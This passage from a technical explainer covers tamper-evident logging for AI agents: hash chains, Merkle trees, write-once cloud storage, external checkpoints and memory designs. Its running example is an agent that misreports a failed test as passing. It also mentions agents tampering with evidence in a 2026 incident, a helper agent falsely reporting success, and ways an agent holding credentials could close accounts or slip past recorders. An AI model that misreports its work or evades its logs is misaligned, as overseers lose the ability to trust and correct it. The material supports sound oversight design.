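If both results match the roots the auditor collected, the first six entries are the same in both logs, because t1-4 and t5-6 went into both calculations. If the operator changed the exit code overnight, t5-6 has changed too, and no three hashes can produce both roots, because the evening's root depends on the old value of t5-6 and the new root depends on the new value. An operator who had cut the log back to four entries and added new ones would fail the same test.

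This is a consistency proof, which Crosby and Wallach call an incremental proof. The auditor can check it without seeing any entries, then discard the older root and keep the newer one.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also build a Merkle tree over each batch of 100 events. Most events took no noticeable extra time, but the one that completed a batch took about 4 milliseconds. Their program compared the entries with the hashes it had stored after each batch, which exposed the changes to the last entry that the plain chain had missed. This works only if the forger can't rewrite the stored hashes too.

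### What the proofs cost

Crosby and Wallach tested their prototype on 80 million log entries, which they made by replaying a record from thirteen of their department's servers twenty times. A proof for an entry picked at random from the whole log averaged 3,100 bytes. With a hash chain, the same proof would take about 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes.

In theory, a proof for 80 million entries needs only 27 hashes, or 540 bytes at the paper's 20 bytes per hash. The measured proofs are bigger partly because each hash came with 20 bytes of searchable labels, and partly because a proof must also include the path to the log's latest entry. Consistency proofs took between 1,200 and 2,500 bytes as the distance between the two roots grew from two entries to two million.

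On one core of an ordinary desktop processor of the time, the prototype added 1,750 entries a second. Signing each new root took 83 percent of that work, and moving the signing to other hardware would raise the rate to an estimated 10,500 a second. The prototype could produce 8,600 proofs a second for recent entries still in memory, but only 32 a second for entries anywhere in the log, because it had to fetch those from disk. The tree took up 13.6 gigabytes, almost as much as the 14.0 gigabytes of log it covered.

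The hardware and the hash function, SHA-1, are long out of date. Researchers have since produced two different inputs with the same SHA-1 hash. A current system would use longer hashes on faster machines. Speed shouldn't be an obstacle for agents in any case, because the department's servers together produced ten entries a second, and an agent that waits for a model's reply before each action usually produces fewer than one a second.

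An operator with a single agent may not need the tree. Crosby and Wallach accept that hash chains are workable where volumes are low or where every auditor receives every entry anyway, and the migration log meets both conditions. An auditor can recompute a chain of ten thousand entries in moments. The tree is worth using when thousands of agents write to one log, or when a customer should see only one entry.

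The tree also lets an auditor ask for all entries of a certain kind and get a proof that the keeper has left none out, which a chain can't easily provide. The recorder flags these entries as it writes them, for example every action that nobody can undo. Each pair in the tree carries the flag if either half does, and the flags go into the hashes. If the live run in entry 7 were the only flagged action in the migration log, the operator would send that entry along with t1-4, t5-6 and t8, and the auditor could see that those three carry no flag. The proof covers only entries that the recorder wrote and flagged correctly.

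### Two versions for two readers

An operator might also keep two logs, giving the auditor one in which the tests failed and the customer one in which they passed. Each log has its own root, and all its proofs are valid, including the consistency proofs as it grows from day to day. Bindschaedler and colleagues split a log in this way at ten positions. Checking the chain and the tree exposed none of the splits, but comparison with roots that the recorder had already stored externally exposed all ten.

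Crosby and Wallach therefore require whoever receives a root to pass it on at once to the auditors, who compare the roots they hold and demand consistency proofs between them. At least one auditor has to be honest. Not everyone has to check everything, but every root needs some chance of being checked. If the operator knows that nobody will ever check a particular root, it can tamper with the entries under it.

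An auditor who has kept the last hash of a hash chain can detect the same changes as one who has kept the root of a hash tree. The tree only makes the proof shorter. It matters much more whether the forger lacks an old key because the recorder destroyed it, or can't reach an old hash because someone else holds it.

The table assumes that the forger can rewrite the whole file and, in every row but the first, recomputes every hash that doesn't need a secret. The rows on changing keys also assume that the forger doesn't have the first key and that the reader checks every seal.

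| Method | Edit | Deletion from the middle | Reordering | Truncation | Two versions for two readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain, careless forger | Detected | Detected | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Hash chain or Merkle tree, no hash kept elsewhere | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Keys that change after each entry | Detected for entries before the break-in | Detected for entries before the break-in | Detected for entries before the break-in | Detected only if the reader knows the log's length or expects a closing entry | Missed for entries after the break-in |
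| Changing keys with one running seal | Detected for entries before the break-in | Detected for entries before the break-in | Detected for entries before the break-in | Detected, unless the forger has an earlier copy of the seal | Missed for entries after the break-in |
| Hash chain or Merkle tree, reader has kept an earlier hash | Detected for entries that the hash covers | Detected for entries that the hash covers | Detected for entries that the hash covers | Detected if the cut removes entries that the hash covers | Detected only if the readers compare hashes |

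## Write-once storage and checkpoints held by others

Someone who controls a log and every copy of its hashes can rewrite the history of the migration without leaving a trace. An operator can guard against this by keeping the entries in storage that prevents their deletion, or by regularly giving the log's latest hash to someone else. The two work best together, because the hash can only reveal that somebody has changed the entries, while the storage preserves the originals.

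### Object locks

The largest cloud providers let customers lock stored files, called objects, against deletion. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes in Amazon's cloud. In governance mode, most users can't delete or overwrite a locked object before a set date, but users with a special permission can. Amazon's web console overrides the lock automatically for these users, so an administrator with the permission can delete a locked log as easily as any other file.

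In compliance mode, nobody can delete the object, change the mode or shorten the retention period, not even the root user, who has the highest rights in the account. The operator can only lengthen the period. If the log contains a customer's personal data, that data has to stay until the period ends, even if the law requires the operator to erase it.

Google Cloud makes a similar distinction between unlocked policies, which users can shorten or remove, and locked ones, which they can't. It also stops customers from destroying the encryption keys of objects under a locked policy, since that would make the objects unreadable without deleting them. Microsoft recommends leaving a policy unlocked only for short tests, typically less than 24 hours. It charges nothing extra for the capacity locked data uses. An operator who advertises "immutable" logs might be using either kind of policy, so customers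 should ask whether it is locked.

Even in strict mode, Amazon's lock protects individual versions of an object, so someone with write access can still upload a new version under the same name. The original is still stored, but an auditor who downloads the current version of the migration log could get a replacement in which the tests passed. The auditor needs to list every version and start with the oldest.

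An object's own lock setting also overrides the bucket's default. If the recorder's account has permission to set lock periods, an intruder who took over the recorder could upload new entries with a one-day lock. The operator can prevent this by setting a minimum lock period for the whole bucket.

These services mostly lock whole files, but a log grows one entry at a time, so the recorder usually has to upload entries in batches. The lock doesn't protect an entry until its batch arrives.

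### What an administrator can still do

According to AWS, the only way to delete an object in compliance mode before its retention period ends is to delete the account that holds it. A thief with a stolen administrator credential might be able to do that, and so might an agent that finds one in a configuration file. AWS emails the root user when an account closes and deletes the contents only after 90 days. Until then, the owner can ask AWS to reopen the account, although they must pay any outstanding bill within 30 days of closure. This delay gives an honest operator time to recover the log, but it doesn't protect the log from an operator who closes the account to destroy it.

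A person has to use the web console to close a standalone account. But companies often group their accounts into an organisation, and an administrator of the organisation can close a member account from the command line. An agent with a shell and that administrator's credential could do the same. Moving the log to a separate account therefore gives less protection than it seems to if both accounts belong to the same organisation.

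When a customer locks a policy in Google's cloud, the service blocks deletion of the project that contains the bucket, but the project's owner has permission to remove that block. In Microsoft's cloud, a storage account can't be deleted while it has a container under a locked policy, according to Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*. An unlocked policy doesn't give this protection. If the customer stops paying, Microsoft applies the ordinary data-retention terms of its contract, whether or not the policy is locked.

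A lock also can't show that a bucket contains the real log. The operator could fill a second locked bucket with altered entries and present that one to the customer. The upload dates would expose a copy made months later, but not a false log that the operator kept alongside the real one from the start.

### The rule for US broker-dealers

The best-known precedent for write-once storage comes from financial regulation. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to require broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, to keep electronic records only in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative, which firms have been able to use since 2023.

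The SEC staff guide *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that a firm may keep records in an ordinary system instead of write-once storage if the system maintains a time-stamped audit trail. The trail must include every change and deletion, the time of each and, where applicable, the person responsible. It must also let the firm recreate the original record.

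The SEC's final rule, *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), describes firms that maintained write-once systems solely to satisfy the regulator. Even SEC staff normally asked for records from the firms' everyday systems, which were easier to search. They used the write-once copy when they suspected that someone had altered a record. The main reason to keep an agent's log in write-once storage is to have a copy to check when someone suspects the same.

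Several commenters wanted the SEC to adopt a looser standard that required only appropriate systems and controls. The SEC refused because it wanted a testable outcome, namely whether a firm can produce the original version of a changed or deleted record. An agent's operator can run the same test by altering an entry in a trial log and asking its staff to recover the original.

The audit-trail alternative seems better suited to an agent's notes than to its action log. The SEC wanted to accommodate business records that change constantly, as notes do. A log entry stating that the tests exited with code 1 never needs an update. The alternative also relies on the firm's own system to record the firm's changes, so a firm that falsified both the record and the trail might go undetected.

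Regulators inspect broker-dealers, which gives these firms a further reason to be careful. A senior executive or an outside party must also sign an undertaking to supply the records if the firm fails to. Before the amendment, only an outside party could sign. An operator outside the financial industry may have no comparable duty, so its customers have more reason to want evidence they can check themselves. WatersTechnology's *Are recordkeeping rules ripe for updates?* reports that the rule is back on the SEC's agenda for 2026, so it may change again.

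### How much a forger can rewrite between checkpoints

A checkpoint is the log's latest hash and its length at a given moment. The recorder gives it to someone the log's keeper doesn't control, who can then detect if any entries it covers are later changed or removed. The checkpoint is only a few dozen bytes and contains none of the entries.

Anything written since the last checkpoint is still exposed:

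```
exposed entries = entries per minute × minutes since the last checkpoint
```

Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a minute, the recorder writes one entry for each, and a checkpoint goes out every five minutes. Just before the next checkpoint, a forger could rewrite 20 × 5 = 100 entries without being detected. If each checkpoint takes two minutes to reach its holder, the maximum rises to 20 × 7 = 140.

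In the migration, the failed test run ended at 14:06:41. With checkpoints at 14:05 and 14:10, a forger would have 3 minutes and 19 seconds to change the exit code. To close this gap before an irreversible action, the recorder can lodge an extra checkpoint and hold the action back until the checkpoint's holder confirms receipt. A checkpoint would then cover the failed test before the script ran on the live database. Brömme (2026) suggests a similar division in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, with immediate checkpoints for events such as data transfers and human approvals, and periodic ones for routine messages.

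If the recorder destroyed each entry's key after use, an intruder who broke in at 14:08 could not forge the test entry, but an operator who had kept the first key still could.

An operator with something to hide could also send its checkpoints late. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an outside party monitor whether checkpoints arrive on schedule. Their recorder lets the agent continue during an outage, so the number of exposed entries grows until the connection returns.

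Brömme wrote his paper after the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal security tests, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI model host. He cites an investigation by METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research that documented attempts to fake, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts. Outside checkpoints would have exposed changes only to records that a recorder had captured and a checkpoint had covered before the tampering.

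### Who can hold a checkpoint

The simplest arrangement is for the operator to email each checkpoint to an auditor or a customer, who keeps it. The operator should sign each checkpoint so that it can't later deny having sent it. Anyone who relies on the auditor has to trust the auditor not to lose the checkpoints or collude with the operator.

A timestamping service shows only that a log existed by a certain time. Brömme traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's 1991 work, which aimed to make it difficult to backdate or forward-date a digital document. RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, defines a common method. The recorder sends a hash of the log to the service, which adds the time, signs both and returns them as a token. An operator who falsifies the log in June can't get a token dated March unless the service cooperates or someone steals its signing key.

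But the service signs any hash it receives. An operator could keep a true log and a false one from the start, get tokens for both, and later destroy the log and tokens it did not want to show. It could also delete the end of the log and withhold the tokens that covered it. Passing every token to a customer as soon as it arrives would prevent both.

A public transparency log, such as Certificate Transparency, is an append-only list that anyone can search. If operators published their checkpoints in one, a customer could look up every checkpoint under an operator's name and notice two conflicting histories. The organisation that runs the list could still show different versions to different people, so readers have to compare what they received.

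A blockchain spreads the list over many independently run computers, so no single organisation can rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues group an agent's entries into batches and send one hash per batch to a small program on the chain. The program stores that hash with a link to the previous hash, the sender's address, the batch number and the time. No part of an entry goes on the chain. Many of the cheaper networks depend on one company to put transactions in order, and an outage at that company would delay new checkpoints but not undo old ones.

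The cost ratings in the table are those of Bindschaedler and colleagues, who measured only the blockchain.

| Holder | Whom or what a reader must trust | Cost per event | Would it reveal two versions of the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor or customer with signed checkpoints | The holder, and the operator's signing key | Negligible, apart from any auditor's fee | Yes, if readers compare with the same holder |
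| Timestamping service | The service and its signing key | Low | No, unless someone else receives the tokens |
| Public transparency log | The organisation that runs it, unless readers compare versions | Low | Yes, if all checkpoints appear under the operator's name |
| Blockchain | The chain's continued operation | Medium | Yes, if readers know the operator's address on the chain |

### What the Flight Recorder tests measured

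Most of the workloads in Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests came from a program that imitated an agent making up to 10,000 tool calls. Logging with the full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The paper describes these totals as the system's added overhead, but plain logging alone took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protections and more detailed entries added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute would produce about 15 megabytes of log a day.

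The slowest events took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to prepare and sign a blockchain transaction after every hundredth entry. A finished product could do this in the background. In a replay of 38 events from five real coding sessions, the full system added about 14 microseconds to the median time per event. None of those events involved a human approval or a delegated task.

To estimate the fees, they sent 100 checkpoints to a test version of Base, a cheaper network built on the Ethereum blockchain. They measured the computing work each one required and multiplied it by assumed prices. The table gives their estimates for 100,000 events, with the delays recalculated for 20 entries a minute.

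| Entries per checkpoint | Time between checkpoints | Fees on Ethereum itself | Fees on a cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 5 minutes | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 50 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

An agent running around the clock with a checkpoint every five minutes would need 288 a day. Those would cost about 66 cents on the cheaper network and nearly $2,000 on Ethereum itself. Fees and exchange rates fluctuate, but the gap is so wide that few operators would choose Ethereum for routine checkpoints.

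In the tampering tests, the hash chain and Merkle batches together revealed every edit, deletion and reordering, but only hashes stored externally revealed a second version of the log. Plain logs revealed none of the tampering, and no configuration raised a false alarm. The perfect scores call for some caution because the genuine hashes were already stored externally when the program checked the false version. The researchers didn't test changes made before the next checkpoint, when up to 100 entries would have been vulnerable.

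That test is also weak evidence for blockchains in particular, because only the configuration with blockchain checkpoints gave any hash to an outside party. Its success shows the value of an outside checkpoint, and an auditor who held the same hashes could have detected the same false versions.

### Whether a blockchain is necessary

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. For two organisations that have already agreed on an auditor, they accept that a timestamping service or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. They think a blockchain becomes worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral intermediary.

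Brömme supports the first part of this argument, even though he too proposes a blockchain. He accepts that timestamping, transparency logs or a blockchain restricted to approved members could do a similar job. He requires the holder to be outside the environment where the agent runs, and warns that readers of a log that the operator controls must still trust the operator. His position paper includes no tests.

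The second part is less convincing, because a blockchain saves the parties from choosing someone to hold the checkpoints but still requires other arrangements in advance. A reader has to know which program and which sender's address belong to the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues have the operator publish these separately, for example in a signed statement. If the operator secretly used a second address for a false log, the chain would hold both histories, and a reader couldn't tell from it which was genuine. The parties also need to agree on who will store the log entries, since a hash can't restore a lost log. The researchers acknowledge both requirements.

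Two companies that already deal with each other may not need an intermediary. The operator can sign each checkpoint and send it directly to the customer. The customer can't forge the operator's signature, so the operator can't plausibly deny having signed.

A public record is more useful when the operator can't predict who will dispute the log. For example, a person whose records the migration destroyed may never have heard of the operator, and so would hold no checkpoints. That person could use either a blockchain or a public transparency log run by an organisation they trust. An operator could also send each checkpoint to two or three unrelated services, so that a forger would have to corrupt all of them.

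## What the agent may read, and how its notes refer to the log

Keeping the log where the agent can't edit it leaves two accounts of the migration, the log and the agent's notes. The fifth log entry records a failed test, but the agent wrote "all tests pass" in its notes. A new session will act on whichever account it reads, so the operator has to decide whether the agent may read the log and how its notes should refer to it.

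### A log the agent never sees

The recorder can send its entries somewhere the agent has no tool to read them, so the agent works from its notes alone. *Airlock* (2026) would allow this, since a program outside the agent's sandbox sends records of the agent's operations to a remote tamper-proof log.

A hidden log gives the agent nothing to exploit and takes up no room in its context window. But the agent can't use it to correct a false note, so the next session may still delete the backup. Hiding the log makes most sense for short jobs, where little depends on the notes, or when ordinary software checks the log before any risky action.

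### A log the agent can read and cite

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a runtime for an agent that works for the same person over weeks. The runtime logs every model call, tool call, safety check and delegated task. The agent has one tool that lists its recent cycles (a cycle is one round of input, work and reply) and another that shows what happened in a given cycle. It also keeps a running narrative and a store of facts. Brady ran a single instance for 23 days, and the log grew to 24,035 entries.

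During that time the agent found faults in both kinds of record. A helper agent that was meant to write and run code had returned "succeeded" on four of five tasks, but the main agent found that it had only produced text and had run nothing. Another time, the agent noticed that the previous day's cycle records were missing, although 20 narrative entries from that day had survived. The fault there was in the log, and the agent's report led to a repair.

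Brady picked these episodes as illustrations and didn't compare the agent with one that had no access to its log. The episodes show that an agent can use its log to find errors, but not how often it would.

Every fact in Springdrift's memory can be traced to the cycle that created it. An agent could also cite individual log entries in its notes. For the migration, honest notes might look like this:

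```
Ran script version 2 on the live database   [entry 7]
Last test: version 1, exit code 1           [entry 5]
Version 2 has not been tested
```

An entry number is a weak reference, because a replacement log could have a different entry 5. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) offers a stronger one. A broker that carries out a coding agent's operations also writes the log, and it returns each record's hash and signature to the agent as a receipt. A note that includes the receipt refers to exactly one record. A receipt for a missing record can also reveal that someone has cut off the end of the log. An operator can't rely on this, though, because the agent may delete its notes.

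A note can cite a log entry and still be false. The agent could wrongly write "all tests pass [entry 5]", and a hurried reader might take the citation as proof. A program can catch the error only if the note states its claim in a form the program can compare with the entry, such as an expected exit code.

### Computing the working memory from the log

In a third design, the agent keeps no independent notes about its past actions. Software reads through the log and works out what the agent needs to know. Starting from an empty state, it applies a fixed rule to each entry in turn:

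```
S_0 = empty
S_i = apply(S_{i-1}, entry_i)
```

Programmers call this a fold. Event sourcing is the wider practice of deriving a system's state from a log. For the migration, the rules might track the current version of the script, the latest test, the version that ran on the live database, and the backup.

| After entry | Current script | Latest test | Run on live database | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
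| 1: reads the table layout | None | None | None | None |
| 2: makes a backup | None | None | None | Kept |
| 3: writes the script | Version 1 | None | None | Kept |
| 4: runs it on a test copy | Version 1 | None | None | Kept |
| 5: tests exit with code 1 | Version 1 | Version 1 failed | None | Kept |
| 6: edits the script | Version 2 | Version 1 failed | None | Kept |
| 7: runs it on the live database | Version 2 | Version 1 failed | Version 2 | Kept |
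| 8: writes "all tests pass" | Version 2 | Version 1 failed | Version 2 | Kept |

The agent starts its next session from the last row, so it learns that an untested version is live. Entry 8 changes nothing because no rule lets the agent's own statements alter the test column. If a designer added such a rule, the false claim would return to the view. When a bad rule makes the view wrong, the designer can correct the rule and rebuild the view from entry 1, but an overwritten note can't be rebuilt this way.

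*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) takes this design furthest. The agent's goal, rules, tool calls and output are all events in one log, and an event can include a reference to the earlier event that caused it. A reader can therefore trace a claim in a finished report back to the model call that produced it.

A model may answer the same question differently the second time, so the software stores each response and reuses it when it replays the log. It can also branch a 200-step run at step 150, change one setting, and rerun only the steps from there on. Nakajima's demonstration produced 671 events from 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, all answered from pre-recorded responses. He reports no results on how well agents perform tasks with this design. Replay slows down as the log grows, and the software would have to process a million-event log from the beginning.

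Such a system can still end up with notes that are independent of the log. Besides the view computed from its log, each agent in *L3M* has its own copy of a file of lasting memories. The agent may edit this copy, and the system puts the text at the top of the agent's instructions when the agent next starts. If the agent wrote "ignore the failing test" there, no log entry would correct it.

Summaries can also introduce false claims into what the agent reads. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit for coding agents that stores every action and result as an event. When the history outgrows the context window, a model usually summarises the older events. The log keeps the originals, but the agent sees the summary instead. Because a model generates the summary, it could contain a false claim that all tests passed. An investigator could find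 the mistake by checking the log, but the agent would be relying on text no more reliable than a note it had written itself.

Wang and colleagues timed their log on 433 recorded coding sessions. Saving an event took a median of 0.2 milliseconds and rebuilding the state took 4.1. In the longest session, which had 358 events, rebuilding took 18.9 milliseconds. With Claude Sonnet 4, the toolkit solved 68.0 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the same as its predecessor. This suggests that event sourcing doesn't hurt performance, although the redesign changed much else. None of the tests measured whether agents had a more accurate picture of their own past.

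*PROJECTMEM* (Malo and Qiu, 2026) describes software that computes a project summary listing each problem with up to three recent attempts that failed or only partly worked. When a developer or agent reverses a decision, the new event identifies the one it replaces. The old decision stays in the log but no longer appears in the summary. If the agent doesn't identify the old event, the summary lists both decisions as current.

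Before editing a file, an agent can ask the software what has already failed there. In Malo and Qiu's six-month study of their own work, 86 of the 427 problems with a recorded fix had at least one failed attempt first. A later warning might help in such cases, but Malo and Qiu didn't measure whether warnings prevented repeated failures.

A memory computed from a log lacks whatever the log leaves out. *ESAA-Conversational* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a shared log for developers who switch between coding agents from different companies. Software uses the log to compute a handover note, a list of decisions and a list of tasks, which nobody edits by hand. But the log records only the visible conversation and leaves out tool calls. For the migration, it would contain the agent's claim that all tests passed but not the exit code that contradicts it. The next agent would receive the false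 claim in an official-looking handover note. The only evidence for the system comes from its own development, which produced 570 events.

### When the only log is inside the harness

A system can compute its memory from an append-only log and still break the rule of separation. In several of these systems, "append-only" means that the software normally only adds entries, but the log isn't protected from someone who changes it another way. Malo and Qiu acknowledge that anyone can edit their log by hand, and that agents write most of the entries and may omit some. Dos Santos Filho leaves hash chains, signatures and outside checkpoints to a later version.

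OpenHands stores events as ordinary files and, by default, runs the agent and its tools in one process without a sandbox. An agent whose shell can write to those files could change the failed test's exit code to 0. The next session would rebuild its memory from the altered file, so this one edit would corrupt both the log and the memory, and comparing them would not reveal it. If the agent kept separate notes, the edit would corrupt only the log. Li and colleagues argue that without an independent log, no other defence has a reliable record to check against.

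*L3M* comes closer to the rule. Only the harness writes the log, and the agent's credential for the underlying storage doesn't cover any agent's log. However, an agent with permission to use an unsandboxed shell could reach the storage directly, and the only safeguard then is the review of each command.

Even there, the agent would read a faulty harness's errors as memories, so the operator still needs a second log, written by a recorder outside the harness.

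### Signing changes to the notes

A fourth approach leaves the memory editable but makes every edit leave a signed trace. Saidi (2026), in *MutMem*, describes a memory system that never deletes an entry in normal use. Each memory has a weight between 0.1 and 3, which determines how readily the system retrieves it. After a good or bad outcome, the system adjusts the weight:

```
j = tanh(good outcomes − bad outcomes)
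new weight = old weight × exp(0.2 × j)
```

A component called the housekeeper signs the change and links it to the previous one, so a reviewer can tell an authorised adjustment from a direct edit to the database. Signing took a median of 4.9 milliseconds over 20 measured changes. A database administrator without the signing key could still rewrite the stored data, but the forged changes would fail an outside check.

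Suppose the note "all tests pass" starts with a weight of 1. After one bad outcome, j is tanh(−1), or about −0.76, and the weight falls to 0.86. The weight would reach its minimum only after twelve bad outcomes in a row. This gradual decline suits a preference that is going out of date, but it is far too slow for a false statement about a test.

MutMem can also label a memory as probable poison, meaning text that an attacker has planted. In a test with 100 attacked questions, ignoring the labels let planted text into the top five retrieved passages for 94 of them, and the system answered 40 percent correctly. Using the labels kept all planted text out and raised accuracy to 65 percent. The detector looks for signs of planted text, so it probably wouldn't notice that an agent had misread a test result. Saidi distinguishes integrity from truth and claims only that the system can establish who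 changed a memory and what it was before.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) shows why a signature alone gives little protection. If an agent reads a hostile web page and summarizes it in its notes, the signature correctly shows that the agent wrote the summary, but not that the content came from a hostile page. The system therefore also records which earlier memories influenced each new one, and how strongly. If a chain of strong links leads back to an untrusted source, the agent can still recall the note, but the system refuses sensitive actions that rely on it.

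In a simulation with scripted attacks and no live model, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack, while the full system stopped all three. Ouyang and Hou then ran six banking cases from AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, on a set-up they had deliberately made vulnerable. The attack succeeded in all six cases with signatures alone and in none with the full system. The default attack succeeded in only one of six cases without any defence, so the benefit for a current model may be smaller than the earlier results suggest.

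The links also weaken with distance. In one simulation, the first link had a strength of 0.9 and each further link was 0.7 times as strong as the one before, so the fifth would have a strength of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. A system that ignored links below 0.3 would lose track of the hostile page, but with a much lower threshold it would presumably treat more notes as suspect when they are harmless.

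None of this would catch the false note in the migration example if the agent had misread the test output, because the note would have a valid signature and would not derive from hostile input. Signed memory can show where a belief came from, but the operator still needs the action log to find out whether the tests passed.

An operator can get some of this protection without a new memory system. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* lists memory updates among the events an agent's log should include. If the recorder copies the text of each note into the log, as in entry 8 of the example, the operator can still read the false claim after the agent deletes the note.

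### Rolling back memory but not the log

Versioned memory also lets a user undo a whole series of edits. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the agent's entire memory each time the memory changes. When a user asks in plain language to undo something, the software finds and restores the matching snapshot. It keeps the full list of memory changes, but the agent sees only the restored version and should answer as though it had learned nothing after that snapshot. Su and colleagues report that the agent did so more consistently than systems that relied on prompts or retrieval alone.

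That behaviour is useful when a user wants an agent to forget a wrong address, but dangerous after the agent has acted. Suppose the operator discovers the failed test and restores the memory from just before action 8. This removes both the false claim that all tests passed and the true statement that the migration is done. In the next session, the agent finds no sign of a migration and may run the script again on a database that already has the new layout.

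The action log still contains the live run because the operator rolled back only the notes. Something has to show the agent that entry before it resumes work. Systems differ in what they restore:

| System | Memory | Log | Outside world |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoMem | Returns to the snapshot | Keeps later memory changes | Not restored |
| L3M | Returns to the chosen turn | Keeps later entries and adds one marking the rewind | Restores the agent's tracked file changes, but not web requests or code it has sent elsewhere |
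| Springdrift | Returns to the chosen backup | Returns to the same backup | Not restored |

Springdrift keeps its memory and its logs in one directory under Git, a version-control system, so restoring an earlier version rolls back both. The later log entries survive in Git's history, but the working log no longer shows them. This is convenient for an operator who wants to recover from a corrupted memory, but it also lets anyone who can restore the memory remove the record of the live migration from the log that the agent and its auditors normally read.

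A rollback should change the notes but only add to the action log. The new entry should record who asked for the rollback and which version they restored. The restored notes should open with a line written by the harness, such as "memory restored to 14:00; log entries 1 to 8 are not reflected here". For the migration, that line matters more than the snapshot.

### Whether the agent should read its log

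The best reason to let an agent read the log is that it can then correct its own notes. An agent that checked entry 5 before deleting the backup would find the failed test. Dixit and colleagues found that reflections improved when a program supplied selected facts from the record. This supports giving agents access, although their agents didn't search a log themselves.

Being able to read the log also helps the agent after a crash. If the harness stops just after the live run starts, the agent never reaches action 8, and its notes don't mention the run. The log still includes the run if the recorder writes an entry before each action. When OpenHands restarts, it looks for actions without results. In tests by Wang and colleagues, this took a median of 7.4 milliseconds, and 32.1 milliseconds for the longest session.

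The strongest objection to letting an agent read its log comes from DeChant, who suggests that an agent's memories may be easier to withhold from it than other kinds of information. An agent can learn general facts from its training or the web, but a detailed history of its actions may exist only in records that the operator controls. DeChant considers such memories crucial to controlling agents, and he lists deception and greater situational awareness (an agent's knowledge of its own circumstances) among the risks of episodic memory. An operator who lets the agent read the log gives up some of that control.

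An agent that reads its log can also learn what the recorder misses. In Springdrift, the agent was answering a question from its operator when it noticed that its current cycle was missing from the store. It said, "I'm running in a cycle that the system can't see," and the discovery helped expose a fault. A less cooperative agent could have used the same discovery to act unobserved. Such an agent could also use entries about refused actions to find requests that the rules allow.

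Old entries may contain hostile text as well. If the log holds the full content of a web page, any instruction planted in that page returns to the model's input whenever the agent looks up the entry. Because the log is append-only, nobody can remove the text from it, even if the agent deletes it from its notes.

Finally, reading the log takes tokens. Springdrift produced 41.3 megabytes of records in 19 working days, or roughly ten million tokens at four characters each. The agent can't read all of that, and even a narrow search can use many tokens. One self-diagnosis that Brady reconstructed took six model calls and 40,756 input tokens. To limit this, dos Santos Filho lets agents request a few entries at a time, such as the last 20 or those around a given event.

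Most of these objections are much weaker for a restricted query tool than for access to the whole file. The tool could return the command, time, exit code and hashes for the agent's own actions, a few entries at a time. It would leave out web pages, other free text, and the recorder's settings and alarms. The recorder should log the queries too, because an agent that keeps looking for gaps in its own record deserves attention. A restricted tool doesn't fully resolve DeChant's objection, so an operator testing whether an agent deceives its overseers should probably keep the log hidden from the agent.

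### When the note and the log disagree

When the log and the notes disagree, neither should automatically be trusted over the other. The log is much better evidence that the tests exited with code 1, because the recorder copied the exit code directly and the agent can't edit the entry. But the missing records in Springdrift show that when an entry is absent, the log may be faulty and the notes correct. Neither the log nor the notes can establish what the database contains now.

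An operator could decide as follows:

| Disagreement | Account to accept | What happens next | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note claims that the tests passed, but the log has exit code 1 | The log | The agent corrects the note and reruns the tests | The operator, and anyone who received the false claim |
| The note claims a second test run, but the log has no entry for it | Neither yet | The agent reruns the tests, and the operator checks the recorder for gaps | The operator |
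| The log shows the live run, but the notes don't mention it | The log | The agent checks the database and updates its notes | The operator, if the run has no recorded result |
| The log shows a completed live run, but the database has the old layout | The database, for its present state | The agent stops work on the migration | The operator |

The kind of field also matters. An exit code is better evidence than a label such as "succeeded", which the helper agent in Springdrift received without running any code. A statement by the model is weaker still, because even a tamper-evident log can prove only that the model made it. When two stored facts conflict, Springdrift keeps the one with the higher confidence score. That would be a poor way to choose between a note and a log entry, since an agent can be confident and wrong.

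A program should make the comparison wherever it can. The model readers that Dai and colleagues tested gained little from the ledger and mostly quoted the agent's own words from it. An agent that searches its log for support could make the same mistake by citing its earlier claim that all tests passed.

For an irreversible action, the program can ignore the notes altogether. Before the agent deletes the backup, it would require both of these conditions:

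```
the log contains a test run with exit code 0
script hash in that test run = script hash in the live run
```

The migration fails both, because the only test run exited with code 1 and used the earlier version of the script. The backup therefore stays, whether the note is false, missing or newly deleted. The check still depends on a complete log and a test suite good enough to justify deleting a backup.

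The program should alert the operator directly, since an agent that misreported the tests might misreport the disagreement too. It should also tell the agent, which can then correct the note and continue. If the person who asked for the migration has already read "migration done, all tests pass", they also need to know about the disagreement. If the log entry is wrong, the recorder should leave it in place and add a correction that refers to it by number.

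## Deleting personal data and secrets from a permanent log

A correction leaves the original entry in place, which is fine for a mistaken exit code but not for the passwords and customer phone numbers that an action log also collects. Suppose the failed test in the migration printed the customer record that caused the failure, and the recorder saved that output with entry 5. Weeks later, the customer asks the company to erase her data. If the operator deletes the entry, the hash chain breaks just as it would after tampering. The operator can remove her data and keep the log verifiable only if the recorder separated the permanent part of each entry from the removable part when it wrote the entry.

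### Keeping secrets out of the log

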